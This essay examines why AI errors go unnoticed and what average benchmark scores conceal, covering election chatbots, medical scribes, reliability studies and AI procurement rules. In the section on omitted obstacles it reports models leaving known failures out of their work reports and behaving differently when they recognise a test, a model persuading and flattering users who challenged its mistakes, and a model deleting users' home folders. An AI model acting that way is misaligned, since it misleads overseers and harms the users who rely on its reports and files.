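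Resampling can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. If the check requires five identical answers, a wrong answer that the model gives half the time will pass about 3% of the time, and one that it gives 90% of the time will pass about 59% of the time. Repeated errors may be common, since the small medical models that Jin and colleagues tested usually gave the same or a compatible wrong answer when they tried again. If stronger models are also more consistent when they are wrong, the check will catch a smaller share of their errors, although it will also withhold fewer of their right answers.

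### Answers to voters

Voting rules are a good test of ordinary chatbots because the answers are on record, change often and matter to people who don't know them. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six chatbots on the US midterm elections for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). They asked each chatbot 15 practical questions for each of ten states, about topics such as registration, identification and postal voting, and compared the answers with official sources.

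Of the 900 answers in English, 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November, a day late. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on information from past elections in 20% of its answers. An old deadline can be especially hard to catch because it was once correct, so a voter who checks it against an old news article may find the same date there.

Another 16% of the answers were incomplete or unclear. De la Fuente and colleagues count only the 12% as potentially misleading in a way that could affect someone's ability to vote. But their definition of an incomplete answer includes one that omits a required step and could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Some of the 16% could therefore do as much harm as a wrong answer, and voters would find the omission harder to notice.

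In Spanish, 55% of the chatbots' answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. The chatbots handled false claims about elections much better. When the researchers asked leading questions based on such claims, no model endorsed them more than 4% of the time. A user who sees a chatbot reject a conspiracy theory may therefore trust it too much on practical questions, such as the registration deadline, which it can still get wrong.

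OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89.3% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for DeepSeek. Even if voters caught none of GPT-5.5's faulty answers, they would miss fewer than with DeepSeek, as long as they missed at least 30% of DeepSeek's. People who ask because they don't know the rules probably miss more than that, so GPT-5.5 is likely to be safer for them.

The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers asked each question only once, and they chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably raised the error rate. They also used five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the safeguards in the public versions.

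Other tests found higher error rates. VOA reported on a 2024 test in which researchers judged 51% of chatbots' election answers inaccurate. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* described a Forum AI test that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. The test that found 12% came only a month later, so much of the difference must come from the questions, the models and the definition of an error. The fall from 51% to 12% therefore doesn't reliably measure progress, though States United's *AI and Elections* also says that accuracy is improving. The same report found that ChatGPT and Google AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters.

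### Obstacles and symptoms left out

An AI agent that works alone for hours usually ends with a report on what it did, and the person who assigned the work may read nothing else. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own account of its November 2026 models. The models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

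Suppose a company asks an agent to total a year's invoices and the agent can't open the file for March. If the agent reports the problem, someone can send the file again. But if it adds up the other eleven months and calls the result the annual total, the company won't know that anything failed. Someone with no expertise could have caught this error if the agent's report had mentioned the missing file.

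OpenAI could detect such omissions because its testers knew what the obstacles were. In ordinary use, someone would have to compare the agent's report with a record of its actions, or at least ask the agent to list every step it couldn't complete. The result is direct evidence that a newer model can be worse at disclosing problems, even if it has fewer of them. GPT-6.2 Astra may also behave differently in ordinary use than in tests, since it showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

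Some doctors now use AI tools to draft a note of each consultation, and errors in these notes can also be hard to notice. Axios describes a May 2026 study at the Yale School of Medicine in which the drafts often left out important details, including how long a symptom had lasted. A note that says only "cough" can look complete, but a cough that has lasted three months may need different tests from one that began a few days ago.

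The first-year medical students in the study used the drafts to revise notes they had written themselves, and the quality of their notes generally didn't decline. They could see when a draft left something out because they had their own version to compare it with. A doctor who has only the AI's draft must rely on memory to notice an omission, and a colleague who reads the note months later has no such memory.

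Even when people suspect an error, the model may persuade them that its output is correct. Axios also describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged mistakes in a model's output. The model responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion rather than correcting itself, and did so more as they pushed back. Someone who doubts a figure would do better to check the original records than to argue with the model that produced it.

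### Developers and "almost right" code

Software developers use AI heavily and can often test the result, so they should be well placed to notice its mistakes. The 2025 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had more than 49,000 respondents. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them was falling. According to ADTmag (2026), 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code took more time.

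These survey answers suggest that plausible errors are a common nuisance, but they come from people who noticed the errors. A developer who misses almost every fault may be more satisfied than one who catches nearly all of them. If complaints fell next year, the tools could have improved or their mistakes could have become harder to see. The 66% is also a share of developers, not of the tools' answers, so it counts someone who met the problem twice the same as someone who meets it every day.

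A change in the survey's possible answers may explain the apparent sharp rise in developers' trust in AI between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. In 2026, more than 87% had some level of trust in AI output (Stack Overflow, 2026), but the most popular answer, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Many developers who distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen that answer without changing their minds. Only 6.6% trusted AI with many tasks including important decisions. The respondents also aren't a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out.

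The 2026 answers are more useful for showing how developers limit the risk. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. People who know the code should catch more of its faults. But developers may think output is easy to verify when it isn't. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some wrong programs passed the students' own tests.

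### How errors come to light

Some failures are hard to overlook. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The model would try to change the setting that tells programs where to find a user's home folder, so that it pointed to a temporary folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the model full access to the computer without the usual protections. Users noticed that their files were gone and reported it, so OpenAI could look for a common cause. If the model had instead changed a few numbers in one of those files, OpenAI might have received no reports.

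Invented quotations usually take longer to surface because they look like real ones. Axios reports that in May 2026 the *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. The book was already out, so its author and publisher had missed them. Knowing about the problem evidently doesn't protect people from it, since earlier that year a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had made up.

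Such cases also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. Anyone who looks for the original can expose a false quotation in a published document, and the supposed speaker has a good reason to object. People outside the organization don't see a wrong regional total in an internal slide. The known cases will therefore make false quotations look more common, relative to bad calculations, than they actually are.

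A case can show who missed an error and what exposed it, which audits and surveys normally don't. But nobody can calculate an error rate from cases, because they don't include a count of similar work that was sound. An audit can measure the error rate, but it doesn't involve real users, so it can't measure what share of errors they accept. Surveys do cover real users, but they only capture the errors those users remember noticing.

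An organisation can fill part of this gap by rechecking a random sample of work it has already accepted. If it rechecks 200 of last year's 5,000 reports and finds 4 errors, its best estimate is 100 undetected errors for the year, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 250, even if its incident log is empty. The people rechecking the work need the original records and enough time to use them, or they will probably accept the same errors again.

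## What an average score leaves out

An organisation that hasn't rechecked any of the work it accepted from a model usually has only published scores to judge the model by. These are averages, and very different sets of mistakes can produce the same average. People can watch for a weakness they know about, but they can't learn where the weaknesses are from an average.

### Strengths in different subjects

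The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a single capability value for each model from its results on many benchmarks, adjusting for how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallower slope. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 index points for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML. A middling score on ARC-AGI therefore indicates a model's capability more precisely and, other things being equal, affects the estimate more. This weighting reflects how well a benchmark separates models, which may have little to do with how useful the tested skill is.

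Epoch AI acknowledges that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, and says it chose one for simplicity. It also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in that field. A model whose mathematics score is above its general score does better in mathematics than its overall results would suggest.

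A model that leads another on the general index can trail it in a specific domain. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. On a software benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and ARC-AGI's slope, the index's formula gives expected scores of about 45% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. With WeirdML's slope, they would be 48% and 54%.

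These figures need dates because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can change when results for other models come in. Comparing one model's September score with another's November score could therefore mislead. By 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart were reporting scores of 169 for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

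Other evaluators disagree about which model is better at software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in software engineering. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score for their performance as coding agents, and GPT-6 Astra cost about 40% less per task. These results could all be right, since they come from different tests. But Claude's lead in Epoch AI's breakdown is probably not due to chance, because Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) had already found the same pattern across most generations of Claude models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also rank the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark but call it bad at software engineering.

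Scores for individual fields are noisier than the overall score because they rest on fewer tasks. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. If each task were graded pass or fail and a model passed half of them, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points for the whole benchmark and 12 for a typical field.

Even within one field, an average can also hide large differences between tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks inside the company was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. A team that spent four fifths of its time on monitoring and the rest on serving code would see an average of about 68%, while a team with the opposite split would see about 36% from the same agents.

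In an overall score, gains in one area can also offset losses in another. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which should mean winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. That combination may suit someone who has to find the errors, since polish can hide them. An overall rating could rise just as much if presentation improved and analysis declined.

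### Which questions a model gets wrong

Two models that each score 90% on 1,000 questions could fail on the same 100 questions or on entirely different ones. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models often share wrong answers, so the overlap is probably larger than chance would produce, but it is rarely complete. If a new model scores 92% and the old one scored 90%, the new one might have fixed 60 errors and introduced 40, but the published scores show only the net gain of 20.

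A new model's errors can do much more harm than the old model's, even if there are fewer of them, because people have learned where to look for the old ones. Suppose a model processes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, 80 of them among the 100 invoices in foreign currencies. An accountant who has noticed this checks only the foreign invoices and catches all 80 errors there, so 20 get through. The company then switches to a model that makes 80 errors, spread evenly across all the invoices. If the accountant still checks only the foreign invoices, she catches about 8 errors and 72 get through. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but the number of undetected errors has more than tripled.

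The new model's errors need not be subtler than the old one's. The accountant's checks no longer work because they were designed for the old model, and she would have to sample invoices of every kind to find that out. To compare the models before switching, the company would need their results on each invoice, because the averages don't show where the errors are.

### Solving a task sometimes or every time

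If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and each run is independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But an agent can also score 90% by always succeeding at nine tenths of the tasks and always failing at the rest.

| | Average score | Tasks solved in all five runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
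| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent is better for someone who can recognise a failure, because they can run the agent again. If failures are hard to recognise, the second may be safer. Once people learn which tasks it fails, they can stop giving it those tasks, whereas the first agent could fail on any task.

A model's average score can differ widely from its chance of succeeding every time or at least once. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch AI's tests on the video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. If runs are independent, it would win five in a row about 90% of the time at the basic difficulty, but only about once in 7,000 sets of five at the hardest. Someone who saw only the best of five runs at the hardest difficulty would still see a win about 61% of the time.

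In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words, but results still varied. They attributed this to causes such as rounding differences and server load.

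They calculate outcome consistency for each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over the tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent did the same thing every time.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Repeated failure could also partly explain this, since some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

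The paper's main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose steadily. This finding needs careful interpretation because overall reliability is also an average. Only a ninth of the score measures whether repeated runs reach the same outcome. Another two ninths measure whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money, so an agent can lose points for reaching the right answer by different routes. This variation matters more to an auditor who has to trace each step than to a customer who just wants the correct refund.

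The agents mostly coped when tools timed out or returned errors, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers rewrote the instructions with typos and abbreviations, as a hurried user might. The drops were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different web search. A benchmark that uses one careful wording per task would not measure this variation.

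### Random and repeated errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate errors that a model repeats from errors that come and go. They use a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

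A simple case uses squared error, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, which splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). At 80%, the error of 0.2 is made up of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so variance accounts for 80% of it. For a question the model always gets wrong, the whole error comes from bias. (The paper mainly uses a related formula based on probabilities, but its authors report similar results with squared error.)

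An average score can't show how many of a model's errors a consistency check would catch. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 20. Both average 80%. When the first model makes an error, asking again will give the right answer 80% of the time, and the disagreement will show that one of the answers is wrong. A majority vote over five attempts would raise its score to about 94%. The second model repeats each error, so neither asking again nor voting would help.

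Hägele and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family answer most questions at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer on harder questions, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy, but their errors were still more random.

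The larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic than the smaller models' on easy general-knowledge questions but more random on the hardest questions, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. If stronger models follow the same pattern, asking a question twice will expose a smaller share of their remaining errors on easy questions, whose answers people are also least likely to check, and might expose a larger share on very hard ones. The largest Qwen3 model in this comparison had 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not extend to today's leading models.

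Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. But averaging only works if the attempts have no lasting effects, as when someone asks a model five times for the capital of a country. It can't undo a wrong refund that an agent has already sent to a customer.

### Credit for admitting ignorance

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, which encourages guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra's rate at its highest effort setting was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly.

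The table shows how much this can matter. The hallucination rates are close to those two figures, but the accuracies are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that usually guesses | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Model that often declines | 53 | 24 | 23 | 29 |

The guesser leads by three points on accuracy, but trails by 13 if each wrong answer carries a one-point penalty. It trails whenever the penalty is more than 3/16 of a point, or about 0.19. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a penalty of 3/16 is appropriate if a model should answer whenever it is at least 16% sure. Almost anyone who relies on the answers would want more certainty than that, so for them the guesser's higher accuracy is misleading. The guesser also produces 40 possible silent failures, compared with 24.

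A model can decline the right questions only if its confidence is lower for the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They distinguish between calibration, whether an agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, and discrimination, whether it reports higher confidence for successes than for failures. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the failures.

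Calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination had improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was practically useless for choosing which results to accept, and only that of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 was modestly useful. Rabanser and colleagues warn that good calibration without discrimination can create a false sense of reliability, because users learn how often an agent fails but get no warning about any particular task.

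Flawed test items distort these measures too. Calibration scores improved after the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks. Before that, an agent that was confident in a correct solution would appear overconfident whenever the official answer was wrong.

### Close scores and the choice of weights

Small differences between averages are often due to chance. Suppose two models take the same 500-question test and one scores two percentage points higher. If the leader alone is right on 25 questions and the other model alone is right on 15, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the leader alone is right on 10 questions and the other model alone is right on none, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The evaluator needs the results for each question to tell these cases apart.

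When an average combines several tests, the ranking can depend on their weights, even if every score is exact.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Equal weights | 20%, 40%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | 68 | 72.7 | 73.2 |

Model A leads only if mathematics gets more than about 31% of the weight, with the rest split evenly. Equal weights put mathematics just above that threshold. Even equal weighting is a decision about how much each subject matters, and so is the choice of which tests to include. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate because they expect advanced AI to have less impact there, so people who work in those fields might reasonably want a different ranking.

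Some leaderboards combine rankings instead of scores, so adding new models can change the order of those already listed. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests and B beats A on the third. If they are the only models listed, A's ranks add up to 4 and B's to 5, so A wins with the lower total. Two weaker models are then added. They come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

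In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat tests as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark diverse when its tests rank the models differently. They found that the more diverse a benchmark was, the more easily irrelevant changes altered its overall ranking. A benchmark of near-identical tests is stable but provides little more information than one of those tests would, whereas a diverse benchmark contains more information that its overall ranking can't represent.

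The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, one of the two researchers, has since published a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. A benchmark can help researchers find better methods even if it is too imprecise to show a user which of two leading models will make fewer mistakes.

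### Whether the test matches its name

A benchmark can give stable, precise scores for the wrong skill. A "legal reasoning" test, for example, might consist of multiple-choice questions about statutes. A model could do well by recalling the statutes and still fail to detect that a contract has no termination clause. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the skill it is meant to measure.

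In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined the skill, chose tasks to represent it and scored the results, which weaken the conclusions that readers can draw. Adding test items would only make the estimate of the wrong skill more precise. A high score on a broad index also doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Hong found that six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, fell short of the standard set for an employee.

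Published scores can also be biased because developers choose which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. On a 500-question test with 90% accuracy, that is about 2.7 percentage points, enough to create an apparent lead. The versions probably do differ in quality, so part of the top-scoring version's advantage is real. But its score still tends to be too high unless the developer tests the chosen version again.

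An index built from published results can be biased because developers may report only flattering scores, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. These steps don't help if a developer has trained a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more.

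### What a single number predicts

Despite these problems, averages contain a lot of information, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. If the underlying scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that when two models are chosen at random, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on another about 77% of the time. This supports the idea of a general capability, similar to the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores.

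The correlation is probably weaker among the models that someone would choose between. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks include models released many years apart, such as GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025. Nearly any test will rank those two in the same order, which raises the correlation. Their consistent ranking is little evidence that two leading models from the same month will also keep their order.

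The index can predict results outside the benchmarks it uses. Epoch AI used it to predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Capability and time horizons have both risen over the years, which makes prediction easier, but the individual benchmarks had much the same advantage.

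Averaging also reduces noise. If four equally precise tests have independent errors, their mean has half the standard error of each one. A user who knows nothing about the models' individual strengths would therefore usually choose better using a broad average than a single test, especially if the models' scores are far apart.

This defence is weaker for rare, serious errors. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, model A makes 60 errors, including 1 serious one, and model B makes 50, including 4 serious ones. B scores one percentage point higher but makes four times as many serious errors. Those errors lower its score by only 0.4 points, which is less than the score's standard error of about 0.7 points. Even an average that perfectly separated the two models on ordinary mistakes would not show that B makes more serious ones.

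General capability may still partly predict serious errors. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI judge look for violations in the customer-service tasks, such as charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission. The most capable recent models from each company broke the rules least often, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem for all the models. A customer may not notice a refund that is slightly too small, so some of these violations could easily become silent failures.

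Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Their safety score has a similar problem, though. It is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, with a low-severity violation counting as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and another with high-severity violations in 1% would therefore both score 99%. They also report frequency and severity separately, which would distinguish the two agents.

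The test was also too small to rule out rare severe violations. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, an agent could finish all 130 runs without a severe violation and still commit one in up to 2.3% of similar tasks. Even that limit assumes that the runs are independent and the judge misses no violations. Repeating the same 26 tasks would reveal little about how the agent handles dangerous requests that weren't among them.

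## Choosing which model to buy

The cost of a model's errors depends on how many it makes and how many the buyer's staff catch. In the invented example below, three models each do the same 1,000 tasks, and reviewers check every result. An error they catch costs €10 to fix, and one they miss costs €1,000.

| | Accuracy | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 45 | 5 | €5,450 |
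| Model B | 95% | 10 | 40 | €40,100 |
| Model C | 92% | 78 | 2 | €2,780 |

Model C has the lowest score but is the best purchase. A and B have the same score, but B's errors cost more than seven times as much as A's because reviewers catch 90% of A's errors and only 20% of B's. Detection rates for real models with equal scores probably differ less than this, because the large differences that Zhou and colleagues found were between generators of very different ability.

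### When the higher score wins

Let e be a model's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and a the share of right outputs that they reject by mistake. If checking an output costs k, a rejection costs c and a missed error costs m, the expected cost per task is

k + c[e × d + (1 − e) × a] + m × e × (1 − d).

The example sets k and a to zero. A buyer would also add the price of the model.

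Model A has 33 fewer caught errors than C but 3 more missed ones, so A is cheaper whenever a missed error costs less than 11 times as much as a caught one (€110 here). Missed errors in internal meeting summaries could easily cost less than that. B is cheaper than A only if missing an error costs less than fixing it, as with a typo in a note nobody will read again.

The best purchase also depends on the price of checking. If nobody checked the results, C would be the most expensive choice at €80,000, compared with €50,000 each for A and B. Checking C's work is worthwhile until it costs about €47 per task. Above that, the cheapest choice is A or B without checking. C would also lose its lead over A if its outputs cost more than €2.67 extra each to check, perhaps because they are longer.

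### What can go wrong

The model that leads an index can be weaker than a rival in the buyer's own field, as GPT-6 Astra was in Epoch AI's software engineering scores. In a guide for policymakers, Stanford HAI suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. It warns, for example, against treating success on mathematical olympiad questions as proof of a broader ability that also needs common sense and adaptability.

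The system on sale may also differ from the one that earned the score. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises a draft testing guide from NIST, the US standards institute. The guide warns that more reasoning effort can inflate a model's results and that a model with internet access may look up the answers. A buyer who pays for a faster, cheaper setting shouldn't expect the same score. Pandey and colleagues point out that app developers who use Apple's on-device model can't get the version that Apple benchmarks.

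Resellers can change a model further. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, notes in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) that agencies often buy models through intermediaries. These intermediaries may add their own instructions, filters or extra training, and may know little about how the developer built the model.

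Suppliers also update models after the sale. An update that raises the average score can still shift errors to tasks that the buyer's staff have learned not to check. It can also fix faults that the buyer found in its own tests, so old test results, good or bad, soon become unreliable.

A buyer who sees a high score may be tempted to save money by checking less. Suppose checking costs €5 per task and the buyer of Model A checks only half of the results. This saves €2,500, but 25 errors now go out unchecked, and the cost of errors rises by about €22,000. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, which covers AI in health care, sets a benchmark that AI note-taking should save at least 0.9 minutes of documentation time per appointment. But it advises hospitals to consider that figure together with the burden of reviewing the notes, their quality and the rate of safety errors.

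An organisation that uses one model everywhere also has the same blind spots everywhere. Suppose ten offices have to process a new tax form, and any given model has a 5% chance of misreading it. If the offices use ten models whose errors are independent, an average of 0.5 offices will misread the form, and comparing their figures with those of the other offices can expose the mistake. If they all use one model, the average is the same, but there is a 5% chance that all ten make the same mistake and their figures agree. Using several suppliers reduces this risk by less than the number of suppliers suggests, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, and the buyer has to test each model.

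### Ontario's AI scribes

Benchmarks influence purchases, although official documents don't show how much. Smith reports that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to support buying decisions, particularly when they are short of time or resources. In the United States, federal agencies must ask vendors of language models for documentation that often includes benchmark scores.

The closest documented case of a purchase that went wrong in this way comes from Ontario, Canada, although the buyer scored bids on weighted criteria and didn't rely on a public benchmark index. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the agency approved them even though evaluators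 had noticed inaccuracies in the notes from most of their systems during the purchasing process, and five vendors had not submitted the required security and privacy assessments.

The accuracy test consisted of two simulated consultations. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 systems had a problem in at least one of them. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) gives a much lower figure of 30% for incomplete notes, so the two sources probably count different kinds of omission. Two consultations were enough to reveal the faults, and Supply Ontario was wrong to approve the systems despite the results.

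A weighted score makes it easy to choose a vendor that does badly on accuracy. If accuracy counts for, say, 10% of a bid's score, a vendor can get no points for accuracy and still score 90%. Raising the weight to 25% would still allow a score of 75%. A minimum mark for accuracy would exclude that vendor whatever the weight.

The auditor recommended both higher weights and minimum marks for security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario refused to raise the weights but agreed to set minimum marks, which may be the more useful half of the recommendation. In its reply, however, it mentioned only security and privacy as the purpose of the minimum marks, so it isn't clear that a system will need a minimum mark for accuracy.

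In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use such systems argue that the most significant finding was that the agency relied on what vendors reported about themselves without independently verifying it. The audit doesn't establish how many errors doctors missed in real notes. The auditor also recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into it. But clicking a button to confirm a review doesn't show that the review catches errors.

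### Government rules and guidance

The US government's main rules for buying AI are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, but not to national security systems or to common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

Agencies must test vendors' systems "to the greatest extent practicable", and should try them in conditions close to real use. Contracts must allow agencies to monitor a system regularly, for example every quarter. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data of its own choosing. The data should resemble what the system will handle in practice, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. Agencies may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then ask for results detailed enough for someone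 else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

The rules on new versions are weaker. OMB encourages, but doesn't require, contract terms under which a new version must meet performance standards before the vendor introduces it, or the vendor must return to the old version if the new one doesn't meet them. Agencies also don't have to count errors by type or severity, or measure how many their staff miss. An agency that tested only for accuracy could follow every rule and still choose Model B.

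OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, supplements these rules. It implements an executive order against ideological bias in government AI, which also requires language models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Agencies must request basic documentation from vendors and may ask for more, such as accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. They must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the order's principles, though users can report only the violations they notice. *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) put the memorandum into effect at the Department of Energy in May, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported similar guidance from the Defense Department in October. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

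The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, goes further in regulating changes to a model after purchase. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause allows the government to run its own automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its work.

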